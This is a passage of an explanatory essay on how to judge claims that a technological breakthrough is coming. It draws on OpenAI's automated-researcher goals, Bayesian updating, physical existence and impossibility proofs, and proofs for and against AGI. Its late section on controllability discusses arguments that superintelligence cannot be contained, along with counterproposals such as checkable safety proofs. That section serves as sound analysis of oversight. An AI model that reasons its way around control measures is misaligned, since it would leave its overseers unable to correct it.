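# How to judge claims that a technological breakthrough is coming when no route to it is known

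## What does a claim that a breakthrough is coming assert?

Technological forecasting is the practice of predicting what people will be able to build, and when. Much of it concerns things engineers already know how to make, such as a cheaper battery of a familiar type, where the open questions are cost and speed. Goals that nobody yet knows how to reach are harder to forecast. Investors, governments and scientists have had to judge claims about such goals for powered flight, nuclear energy, fusion power and quantum computers, and they now face similar claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. People have long made confident predictions on both sides. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites some authors who declared AI impossible and others who said it was imminent.

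A claim of this kind packs several assertions into one sentence, and each needs its own evidence. In October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced two dated goals. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had in mind a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. The goal for March 2028 breaks down into five assertions:

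1. The goal is possible: a machine can do AI research without a person directing it.
2. Somebody knows a route to it, or will find one. Pachocki pointed to continued scaling of deep learning (training ever larger neural networks), and especially to "in-context compute", the computing power that a model spends while it reasons about a problem.
3. People will make the effort. OpenAI put its commitments to computing capacity at about $1.4 trillion.
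4. The work will succeed by a date, March 2028.
5. The speaker is this confident, and no more. Altman conceded that OpenAI might fail totally.

A claim that a breakthrough is coming by a certain date asserts that the breakthrough is possible, that somebody will find a route to it, that the effort will continue and that it will succeed by that date. The probability that all four are true is the product of their probabilities, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Suppose a listener gives 95% to possibility, 70% to somebody finding a route, 90% to the effort continuing and 50% to success by March 2028. The whole claim then has a probability of about 30%, even though the listener thought each part at least as likely as not.

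Confidence describes the speaker's state of mind and is not part of the chain. A speaker can be right about the machine and still misjudge how likely it is.

A denial can be broken down in the same way. A critic who says "not by March 2028" needs only one part of the claim to be false, but one who says "never" has to show that the goal is impossible, that nobody will ever find a route, or that people will give up for good. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, observe that competing experts often make broad arguments that don't address each other's points, and they recommend identifying the hidden assumption on which the two sides differ. One critic of the March 2028 claim may doubt the route and another only the date, so rebutting the first doesn't answer the second.

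### Evidence that bears on the wrong assertion

Spending is evidence of effort, though people often offer it as evidence of a route or a date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported on its researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code over many steps. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computation a day by mid-August, and the research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. OpenAI is plainly trying hard, but nobody can tell from these figures whether the work will lead to an autonomous researcher. OpenAI also cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the figures, because the tasks that resist automation become the bottleneck.

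In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal on time and was making "strong progress" toward the automated researcher. This is better evidence, though less direct than it seems. OpenAI used its own metrics, as Fortune (2026) noted. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, whereas an automated researcher, in Fortune's account, would set its own research questions. The September data offer little evidence on that difference. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Reaching the intern goal is therefore evidence about whether OpenAI meets its deadlines and about part of the route to an automated researcher, but much weaker evidence about the part that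 separates an intern from a researcher.

Similarly, people can infer too much from an early result. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when first results from a project called RLSlow convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. That inference held up, and such models are now widely used. He also became convinced that night that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than humans in his lifetime. This second conclusion may also be true, but it requires much more than a training method that scales.

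Some claims offer confidence as evidence of a route. On 5 January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no timeline, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out, and the phrase "traditionally understood" leaves the goal imprecise. Reports of the company's definition of AGI differ enough that a system could meet one version but not the other: VentureBeat gave it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", while Time gave it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

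A claim's content can also change while its date stays the same. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems alongside its own researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) compared this with the October wording and interpreted it as a retreat from full autonomy, for reasons that might be technical or societal. The goal's name did not change. Altman and Pachocki still listed building an "automated AI researcher" among OpenAI's three main goals, and in September OpenAI used the same phrase for a system that can work under human supervision. If AI systems do 40% of OpenAI's research in March 2028, with people choosing the questions, the June statement will arguably have come true and the October one will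 have failed.

Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting a checkable statement from a claim before arguing about it. They warn that the extracted statement usually rules out less than the original claim seemed to, and that people are tempted to make the claims they like more modest and the ones they dislike more extreme.

### Breakthroughs, known routes and trends

A breakthrough is an advance that needs an idea, discovery or result that nobody has yet. A known route to a goal is a stated sequence of steps, none of which depends on an undiscovered method. Such a route can still be long, expensive and full of engineering problems.

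The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Not even wrong*, illustrates the difference with two machines that looked like toys. The Wright brothers' Flier flew about 200 metres, but nothing in principle stopped it from getting much better, and six years later Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack, flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel per second. Engineers in 1962 could calculate that half an hour in the air would take nearly two tonnes of fuel, more than anyone can carry on their back.

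The inventor Hiram Maxim's case falls between those two. By his own account, he had solved everything about flight in the late nineteenth century except the engine. He could not build a steam engine with enough power for its weight, a problem then solved by the internal combustion engine, which came from outside his programme. Evans concludes that hoping for something new, without knowing what or when, is not a plan. That seems right about Maxim's plan, yet a forecaster in Maxim's day who said "flight will come, I cannot tell you how" would have been correct. Even when no route is known, people may still discover one.

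A forecaster can also extend a measured trend without understanding what drives it. Armstrong and colleagues call this a non-causal model, and their example of a very successful one is Moore's law, the long regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. For AI, the research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch found the best score rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI, using its own version of the index, measured a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At those rates, the score would rise by roughly 19 or 22 points from November 2026 to March 2028. Neither figure is enough to predict whether a system will choose good research questions,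 because nobody has identified the score at which that ability begins.

A smooth trend can also include breakthroughs. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that when OpenAI asked its staff where the central ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model had come from, the pretraining researchers credited all of them to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The trend continued partly because new ideas kept coming. Anyone who extends it is betting that ideas will keep coming at about the same rate, which is often a decent bet but isn't the same as knowing the steps.

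The choice of what to measure can affect a trend. Infobae reports that OpenAI's success rate for agents on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. It also reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they give the agents.

### Four positions that people run together

"We know how" is the strongest claim a person can make about a goal they haven't yet reached. It means both that the goal is possible and that the speaker knows a route to it, so a listener can fairly ask for the steps. Altman made this claim in January 2025.

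The claim "We do not know how, but it is possible" asserts much less. People usually support it with an existence proof, a working example in nature or a laboratory, as birds were for flight. Armstrong and colleagues cite the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology. That view is roughly of this kind, because it makes AI depend on an undiscovered idea without ruling it out.

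Someone who says "We do not know whether it is possible" admits to not knowing whether the goal can be reached, as well as how to reach it. People seldom consider this position in public debate, perhaps because it doesn't make an eye-catching headline.

The claim that a breakthrough is impossible is as strong as the claim that we know how to achieve it. It needs an impossibility proof, which shows from stated premises that nobody can reach the goal. For example, conservation of energy implies that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

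People often confuse these claims. Sceptics turn "nobody knows how" into "impossible", while enthusiasts turn "nobody has shown it to be impossible" into "possible", and then into "soon". Careful writers can invite the same confusion. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned, full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better successors while still acting as people intend. The word "yet" suggests that a safe way exists, but the sentence doesn't establish this, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI lacks only the method or also lacks grounds for thinking that there is one.

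### From a prior to a posterior

No single piece of evidence proves or refutes most claims about breakthroughs, so a person judging such a claim has to adjust its probability by the right amount. The prior is the probability they give the claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The prior often comes from a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event happens in a defined set of comparable cases.

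The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule connects the three, and it is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Take the claim that OpenAI will have a system that sets and pursues its own research questions by March 2028, and suppose that a listener starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The evidence is that OpenAI met its intern goal on time. Say that this had a 90% chance of happening if the larger claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 9, and the posterior is 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such claims 10 are true, and 9 of those show the milestone; 90 are false, and 27 of those show it too. Among the 36 claims with a milestone, 9 are true, or a quarter. (All of these numbers are made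 up to show the method.)

The result of that calculation depends mostly on the 30%. A company that defines its own milestone and judges its own result is more likely to announce success even if the larger goal is out of reach. A more lenient test brings the ratio closer to 1, and evidence with a ratio of 1 gives no reason to change the estimate.

Ridicule is almost useless as evidence of whether a technology will work. People have laughed at machines that later worked and at machines that never did, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. Evans describes two equal and opposite fallacies: dismissing a technology because it looks like a toy, and defending it because people always say that about new technologies.

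Another error is to count repeated reports as separate evidence. iXBT and Infobae both covered the same OpenAI report of 18 November 2026, so a reader who saw both articles had learned of only one set of measurements. Multiplying by a second likelihood ratio is valid only if the second item would still be informative to someone who already knew the first.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. Of forty events given a 25% chance, about ten should occur. A single claim can't show whether a speaker is well calibrated, and a speaker who gives no number can't be tested at all. Altman candidly admitted that OpenAI might totally fail, but that statement is as consistent with a 5% chance of failure as with a 95% chance.

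### The outside view and the inside view

A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as Pachocki's route, the agents' success rates and the number of chips. The outside view involves first looking at how comparable cases turned out, without considering those details. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in at least some fields. A natural way to combine the two is to take the prior from the outside view and update it using likelihood ratios for the details of the case.

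People can disagree about which claims are "comparable". The March 2028 claim is one of the research goals for which OpenAI has publicly set a date. The intern is one success in that set by the company's own assessment, which is far too little to give a rate. The claim is also one of the dated promises of human-level AI that researchers have made since the 1950s, and some of the early ones famously failed. Others might compare it with short extrapolations of measured trends, or with large corporate projects of any kind, which run late for reasons that have nothing to do with missing ideas.

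Armstrong and colleagues complain that forecasters rarely justify their groupings beyond a general similarity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil grouped AI with transistor counts and other computing quantities that had grown exponentially, and concluded that AI would follow the same curve. The economist Robin Hanson treated the growth of the human brain, hunting, agriculture and industry as one series of revolutions and used their spacing to predict the next.

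To test such a grouping, Armstrong and colleagues propose imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. Hanson's grouping does badly, because industry might have started with the ancient Greeks, or much later if Europe had lacked coal, and either change would have moved the predicted date. Moore's law does better, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it, though it may depend on a free market. The test is rough and relies on judgements about what might have happened, so passing it is weaker evidence that a grouping is sound than failing it is that the grouping is fragile.

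A forecaster can still write down the rule for membership before looking at the outcomes, and make sure that the rule includes failures. "Inventions that people mocked and that then succeeded" is not a valid comparison set, because its definition includes only successes. It also helps to try several defensible sets and report the range of results, since the choice of set can affect the estimate more than anything learned afterwards. Two people who agree on every fact about OpenAI, and who both give the intern a likelihood ratio of 3, will end at 14% and 75% if one chose a set with a base rate of 5% and the other a set with a base rate of 50%.

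## What can show that a goal is possible or impossible?

A forecaster who looks for a base rate for the March 2028 claim assumes that a machine can do AI research without a person directing it. If no machine can, the choice of comparison set doesn't matter. Possibility is the only step in the argument that people can sometimes settle conclusively, either by pointing to a working example or by proving that none can exist.

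### Shown possible, shown impossible, or merely stated

The philosopher Gregor Betz developed a useful vocabulary for this problem while writing about climate forecasts, where scientists often have no trustworthy probabilities. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), he argued that forecasters should distinguish between three types of possibility. Verified possibilities are outcomes that people have shown to be possible, and falsified ones are outcomes that people have shown to be impossible. The third type has been stated, but nobody has shown it to be either.

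A goal is shown to be possible or impossible relative to background knowledge, which is whatever people currently accept about the subject. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, points out that verifying an idea achieves less than falsifying one. If we verify that a machine could run its own research, we have shown only that the idea is consistent with what we know, and the machine may still never exist. Falsifying the idea would rule out the machine at every date, given what we know. Either result could be overturned if the background knowledge turns out to be wrong.

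Most claims about breakthroughs have been neither verified nor falsified, and forecasters disagree about whether to count such claims as possible. Curry (2010), a climate scientist who has summarised Betz's work, describes two rules for deciding. Modal inductivism counts an outcome as possible only if someone can positively infer this from background knowledge. Modal falsificationism counts any outcome people can imagine as possible unless they can show that it is incompatible with that knowledge. Curry (2019) describes the difference as whether the burden of proof falls on the person who asserts a possibility or the person who denies it.

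Neither rule works well for breakthroughs. Inductivism excludes most of them because they depend on undiscovered ideas. A forecaster in 1930 could not have inferred a nuclear chain reaction driven by neutrons, since James Chadwick had not yet discovered the neutron. Norton's *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* defends a similarly strict view, that the possible is what our evidence positively allows. Betz worried that a panel that lists only the futures its models can derive may leave out a catastrophe that nobody has ruled out.

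Falsificationism has the opposite fault, because it counts too many goals as possible. It counts a cure for ageing by next spring as possible, and the less people know about a subject, the more goals it counts as possible.

Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, avoids this dilemma by having the forecaster keep all the ideas and state what people have shown about each. For example, the forecaster would say "nobody has shown that a machine can set its own research questions, and nobody has shown that it can't" rather than "it's possible". An enthusiast and a sceptic could both agree with the first statement.

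Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, objects that Betz makes it too hard to verify that an outcome is possible, because he requires it to be logically consistent with everything we know. Climate models contain simplifications that scientists know to be false, so a simulation alone can't meet that standard. Katzav examined how researchers assess whether tall Antarctic ice cliffs might collapse one after another, helping to raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100, and found that they apply a weaker standard. He proposes that an outcome is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with an approximately correct account of the circumstances and mechanisms involved. This is closer to the reasoning of engineers, who don't check a design against everything that is known. Not knowing that an outcome is false still isn't enough, because someone has to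 show that something like the real mechanisms could produce it.

Dethier (2023) argues in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* that the approach lacks a good motivation, conflicts with successful scientific practice and cannot correct for known biases. Katzav replies in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that his complaint was that nobody can reliably tell what a model's past successes imply about its uncertain predictions, not that models are idealised. He argues that people can give a supervolcanic eruption by 2100 a low probability because they know that such eruptions are rare. But nobody yet knows whether collapsing ice cliffs can add much to sea levels by then, so a low probability would conceal that ignorance.

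An undiscovered route to a technology resembles the ice cliffs more than the volcano. But Dethier has a point. One goal can be far more promising than another even when neither has been shown to be impossible, and investors and legislators will want at least rough odds.

### What a working example settles

An existence proof is the quickest way to show that something is possible. Birds showed that things heavier than air can fly, but they left most engineering questions open. The heaviest flying birds weigh less than about 20 kg, whereas the Wright brothers' Flyer weighed about 340 kg with its pilot, so showing that a machine could carry a person required a further argument about wings, speed and power. Birds were also a poor guide to method, because they flap their wings for both lift and thrust, while successful aeroplanes use fixed wings for lift and a separate engine for thrust.

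The Sun shows that light atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy for billions of years. But gravity holds the Sun together, and even the Sun's centre produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, roughly as much as a compost heap. A reactor that holds its fuel with magnetic fields has to run about ten times hotter than the Sun's core. Later demonstrations came closer to what fusion engineers want. The first hydrogen bomb, in 1952, showed that people could release fusion energy on a large scale. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy to a target and got 3.15 megajoules from the fuel inside it, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. None of these examples shows that a fusion plant can sell electricity at a profit.

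For AI, the usual existence proof is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on about 20 watts. Human researchers choose their own questions and pursue them, so a physical system can do what OpenAI's 2028 goal requires. To conclude that a digital computer can do it too, people need another premise. They often use the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy.

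Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, dispute this premise and argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour we cannot capture in the kinds of models we can generate, with or without computers. A machine would have to act in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, where, roughly, past averages don't reliably predict what comes next, and they believe nobody will ever build the models this requires. They also reject rising benchmark scores as evidence, citing contaminated training data and badly constructed tests.

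Landgrebe and Smith may be right about the mathematics of complex systems, but their conclusion about AGI also depends on the premise that a machine must model such a system completely to act well in it. Humans live in those same environments, and nobody thinks our brains contain complete models of them. We get by with rough models and frequent corrections. Landgrebe and Smith's result about models does not by itself show that a machine cannot do the same.

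The brain doesn't show how engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence, what it would cost or when they could do it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours, and nobody knows how much of that process engineers can skip. The brain also doesn't show that intelligence far above the human level is possible, or that people could keep it under control.

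### Arguing from physical law

People can sometimes show by calculation that something is possible when nature offers no example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that links the speed a rocket gains (Δv) to the speed of its exhaust (v) and to its mass with fuel (m₀) and without (m₁):

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Reaching orbit takes a speed change of about 9.4 km per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km per second, so the loaded rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one. Propellant then makes up 88% of the launch weight, which is high but feasible. Nobody in 1903 could have built that rocket, but this kind of arithmetic was enough to show that known physics did not forbid it. The same kind of calculation showed that the Bell Rocket Belt could not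 make long flights.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the term "exploratory engineering" for designing a device that nobody has the tools to make, using only well-established physics, and calculating what it would do if it existed. He applied the method to molecular machines in *Nanosystems* (1992). Since nobody is about to build the device, the design can be crude as long as it is easy to analyse and has large safety margins for whatever the calculation misses. A successful analysis sets a lower bound on what future technology can do, but it doesn't show how to make the first machine.

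Drexler proposed factories in which stiff molecular arms would press reactive molecules together exactly where a new bond should form. An obvious worry is heat, because everything at room temperature jiggles. The typical displacement (σ) of an arm's tip depends on the temperature (T), the arm's stiffness (s) and Boltzmann's constant (k):

σ = √(kT / s)

The tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so heat alone would not make the arm miss its target.

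Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, objected in *Scientific American* in 2001 that the real difficulty was chemistry. Many atoms around a bond move during a reaction, and he argued that controlling all of them would take many manipulator "fingers". The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

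In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed a finger for each atom. In his proposal, a single tool would bring a reactive group to the right place, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. He cited enzymes and the ribosome, the cell's protein-building machinery, as proof that molecular assembly is possible. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and make only biological materials, so they don't show that anyone can assemble other materials the same way.

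The "fat fingers" objection is weak against Drexler's design, because it has no such fingers. Smalley's reply about enzymes is much stronger. Enzymes work in water, which doesn't show that a dry factory could make diamond, and a calculation about stiffness doesn't show that each reaction will go as planned. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speeds that such systems might attain, and it called for experiments. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues had already pulled a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back by mechanical contact alone. This showed that some atoms can be placed mechanically, but nobody has verified or falsified Drexler's well-argued idea for a factory.

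Exploratory engineering depends on equations that connect a design to its performance. No known equation connects the design of a neural network to its ability to choose a good research question, so nobody can calculate whether a design for an automated AI researcher would work, the way Tsiolkovsky calculated that a rocket could reach space.

### Kinds of impossibility

People who call a goal impossible may mean that it is ruled out by logic, physical law, the limits of a particular method, or cost. Logical limits are the firmest, since no discovery about the universe could let anyone find the largest prime number. A physical limit holds as long as the law is correct and applies to the machine. Conservation of energy doesn't rule out a device that runs for years on daylight or changes in air pressure, even if someone who misses the energy source mistakes it for perpetual motion.

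A goal can be impossible by one method and possible but too expensive by another, as with making gold from other metals. Alchemists failed because chemical reactions leave atomic nuclei unchanged. In 1980 physicists at Berkeley made a minute quantity of gold from bismuth by using an accelerator to knock particles out of its nuclei. This did not contradict the earlier limit, which applied only to chemical methods. Running the accelerator cost vastly more than the gold was worth.

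Computing costs often fall, but the work a computation requires can grow so quickly with the size of the problem that cheaper machines hardly help. Trying every setting of 100 on-off switches takes 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that made a billion billion attempts per second would need about 40,000 years, and each extra switch would double the time. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. They strongly suspect that many important problems are intractable but haven't proved it.

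### A proof that has held

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no computer program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that somebody had written such a checker, called H. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D takes the text of any program as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text.
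3. If H's answer is "stops", D runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Turing's result, which has held for ninety years, applies to a checker that must handle every program, always answer and always be right. A checker that may sometimes answer "don't know" is still possible, and can be useful. In the 2000s, researchers at Microsoft built one called Terminator, which proved that particular pieces of code, such as the drivers that connect a computer to its hardware, would finish their work. It failed to find an answer for some programs, as every tool of this kind must.

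### Two sound proofs that did not cover the solution

In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope cannot separate details that are closer together than about

d = λ / (2 × NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 500 nanometres and an excellent lens with a numerical aperture of 1.4, the limit is about 180 nanometres, far larger than a protein. Light from a single point spreads into a spot about that wide, so the spots from two close neighbours merge.

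The limit holds only if neighbouring points shine at the same time. In 1994, Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed a way around it. One laser makes the fluorescent molecules in a small spot glow, and a second, ring-shaped beam switches off all but those in the middle. The smallest visible detail then shrinks by a factor of about √(1 + I/Iₛ), where I is the intensity of the ring-shaped beam and Iₛ is a constant of the fluorescent dye. If I is 99 times Iₛ, the limit falls from 180 nanometres to 18.

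In 2006, Eric Betzig and colleagues used a different method, switching on a few scattered molecules at a time so that their blurred spots did not overlap. They calculated the centre of each spot and combined thousands of such images. The error in locating a centre shrinks with the square root of the number of photons collected, so collecting 400 photons makes the location about 20 times more precise than collecting one. Every spot in these microscopes is still as blurred as Abbe's physics implies. Hell and Betzig shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with William Moerner for finding ways to see detail finer than that blur.

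In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on the simple neural networks of their day. A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold, θ. Suppose we want a perceptron that switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each input is 1 when on and 0 when off, and the weights are w₁ and w₂.

- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the perceptron must stay off, so θ is at least 0.
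- With one input on, it must switch on, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ.
- With both inputs on, it must stay off, so w₁ + w₂ is at most θ.

But if each weight is greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ isn't negative, so no choice of weights satisfies all the conditions. Minsky and Papert proved far more general results, including that a perceptron can determine whether an image has an odd number of lit points only if at least one of its component detectors takes input from every point in the image.

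This time the premise is that the network has only one layer of adjustable weights. An extra layer makes the two-input task easy, because one unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the output unit can combine the results. Researchers already knew that layered networks could do this, but they lacked a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert wrote that their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension to more layers would be sterile, and they invited others to test it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well a method called backpropagation could train such networks. It works backwards from the error in the output to adjust the weights in every layer. Networks with many layers now underlie most of modern AI, so the guess about them was wrong, although the theorems remain true.

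Abbe's limit and the perceptron theorems suggest that a reader can test any impossibility proof by finding the premise an inventor would have to violate to succeed, then asking whether anything prevents the inventor from doing so.

### Is it intractable to learn human-like intelligence?

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues claim to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI systems people build in the short run are "at best decoys". ScienceBlog quoted the team making a broader claim, that there is "no conceivable method of achieving what big tech companies promise".

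Their argument begins with an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. From these she must find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves in a human-like way noticeably more often than random guessing would. The team call this task AI-by-Learning. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

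Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

where s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of suitable behaviours in it, and B is the set of all behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the size of the situations, n, increases, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This is a modest requirement, which makes a proof of intractability all the more striking.

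The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies data and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts it perfectly or no short program does meaningfully better than chance, and the problem is to determine which. On a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can do this in general. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could solve the problem efficiently by running her method on the data and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. So, on the same assumption, her method cannot exist.

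Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that a result of this kind holds for arbitrary data, but denies that it covers human behaviour. In the informal account, the examples are pairs of situations and human behaviours, but in the formal proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that every efficient learning method fails on some source of data, which computer scientists have long known, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is such a source.

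Guerzhoy demonstrates the gap by applying the proof to other tasks. If we replace human-like cognition with classifying the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then show that learning this task is intractable, although researchers trained a network to do it in 2012. It would even apply to learning whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level, which is trivial.

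Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to have regularities of their own. A learning method whose built-in tendencies, or inductive biases, suit such structure can succeed even if it would fail on arbitrary data. Convolutional networks, which helped to solve ImageNet, probably worked well because their design suited natural images.

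Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose outputs nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small and that people use pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include those written steps, learning may become easier. If somebody deliberately leaves them out, the task may become impossible for an uninteresting reason, just as nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. He doesn't claim that a repair is impossible, and he says he has not proved that human-like AI is learnable.

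His objection seems decisive against the proof as published. Even a repaired proof would be far from showing that there is "no conceivable method". The theorem is about learning from examples of behaviour, but engineers can also let a system learn by trial and error or build in structure by hand. It also describes how the amount of computation grows as situations get larger, so it gives no figure for a system of any particular size. The team may still be right that AGI is out of reach, but this theorem is only weak evidence for that.

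### Can anyone control advanced AI?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He draws on many fields, and his most formal arguments come from results like Turing's.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues gave a clear version of one such argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Any harmless program can be built into a new one that runs it to the end and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if the original stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program would cause harm could therefore solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

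Critics answer that nobody needs a method that can decide whether any given program is safe. Engineers choose which system to run, so they could reject every program they can't show to be safe, including many that would have been harmless. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a strategy of this kind, which would require advanced systems to come with safety proofs that a simple program can check. Turing's theorem doesn't rule this out, just as it didn't prevent Microsoft from checking drivers.

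Yampolskiy also offers a paradox in which a fully obedient AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done as ordered. This shows that no system can carry out every order a person can phrase. But people who could control an AI in every respect except self-contradictory orders would still have all the control they wanted.

Yampolskiy's arguments about practical difficulties are stronger. Nobody has defined harm precisely enough to use in a proof, modern neural networks are very hard to analyse formally, and anyone who relies on a proof checker must also trust the checker. He also argues that a low failure rate is not good enough for a system that makes enormous numbers of decisions. If each decision has a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, a billion decisions carry about a 63% chance of at least one, assuming that the failures are independent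 and nobody corrects the problem along the way. These are serious reasons to expect AI control to be difficult, but to conclude that it is impossible, Yampolskiy must also assume that nobody will ever find a way round them.

He correctly points out that nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligence, and he thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who want to build one. That may be a wise rule for deciding what to build, since the builders would be exposing everyone else to the risk, but it isn't evidence that control is impossible. Full control of a system much more capable than people remains unverified, and the theorems rule out only a version of it that requires perfect foresight about every possible program.

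## Does a long failed search show that there is nothing to find?

For more than two thousand years, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. People also tried for about 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles succeeded in 1994. An observer in 1850 could not have told from the length of the two searches which goal was reachable.

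Most disputed goals have neither a working example nor an impossibility proof, so people argue from the record of attempts. Sceptics point out that researchers have tried to build a machine with human-level intelligence since the 1950s, and enthusiasts answer that people tried to fly for much longer before they succeeded. Bayes's rule shows how much such failures should count.

### The power of a search

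Let p be the prior probability that the goal is reachable. Let s be the power of the search so far, meaning the chance that it would have succeeded by now if the goal were reachable. A search can fail in two ways:

- The goal is reachable and the searchers missed it. This has probability p(1 − s).
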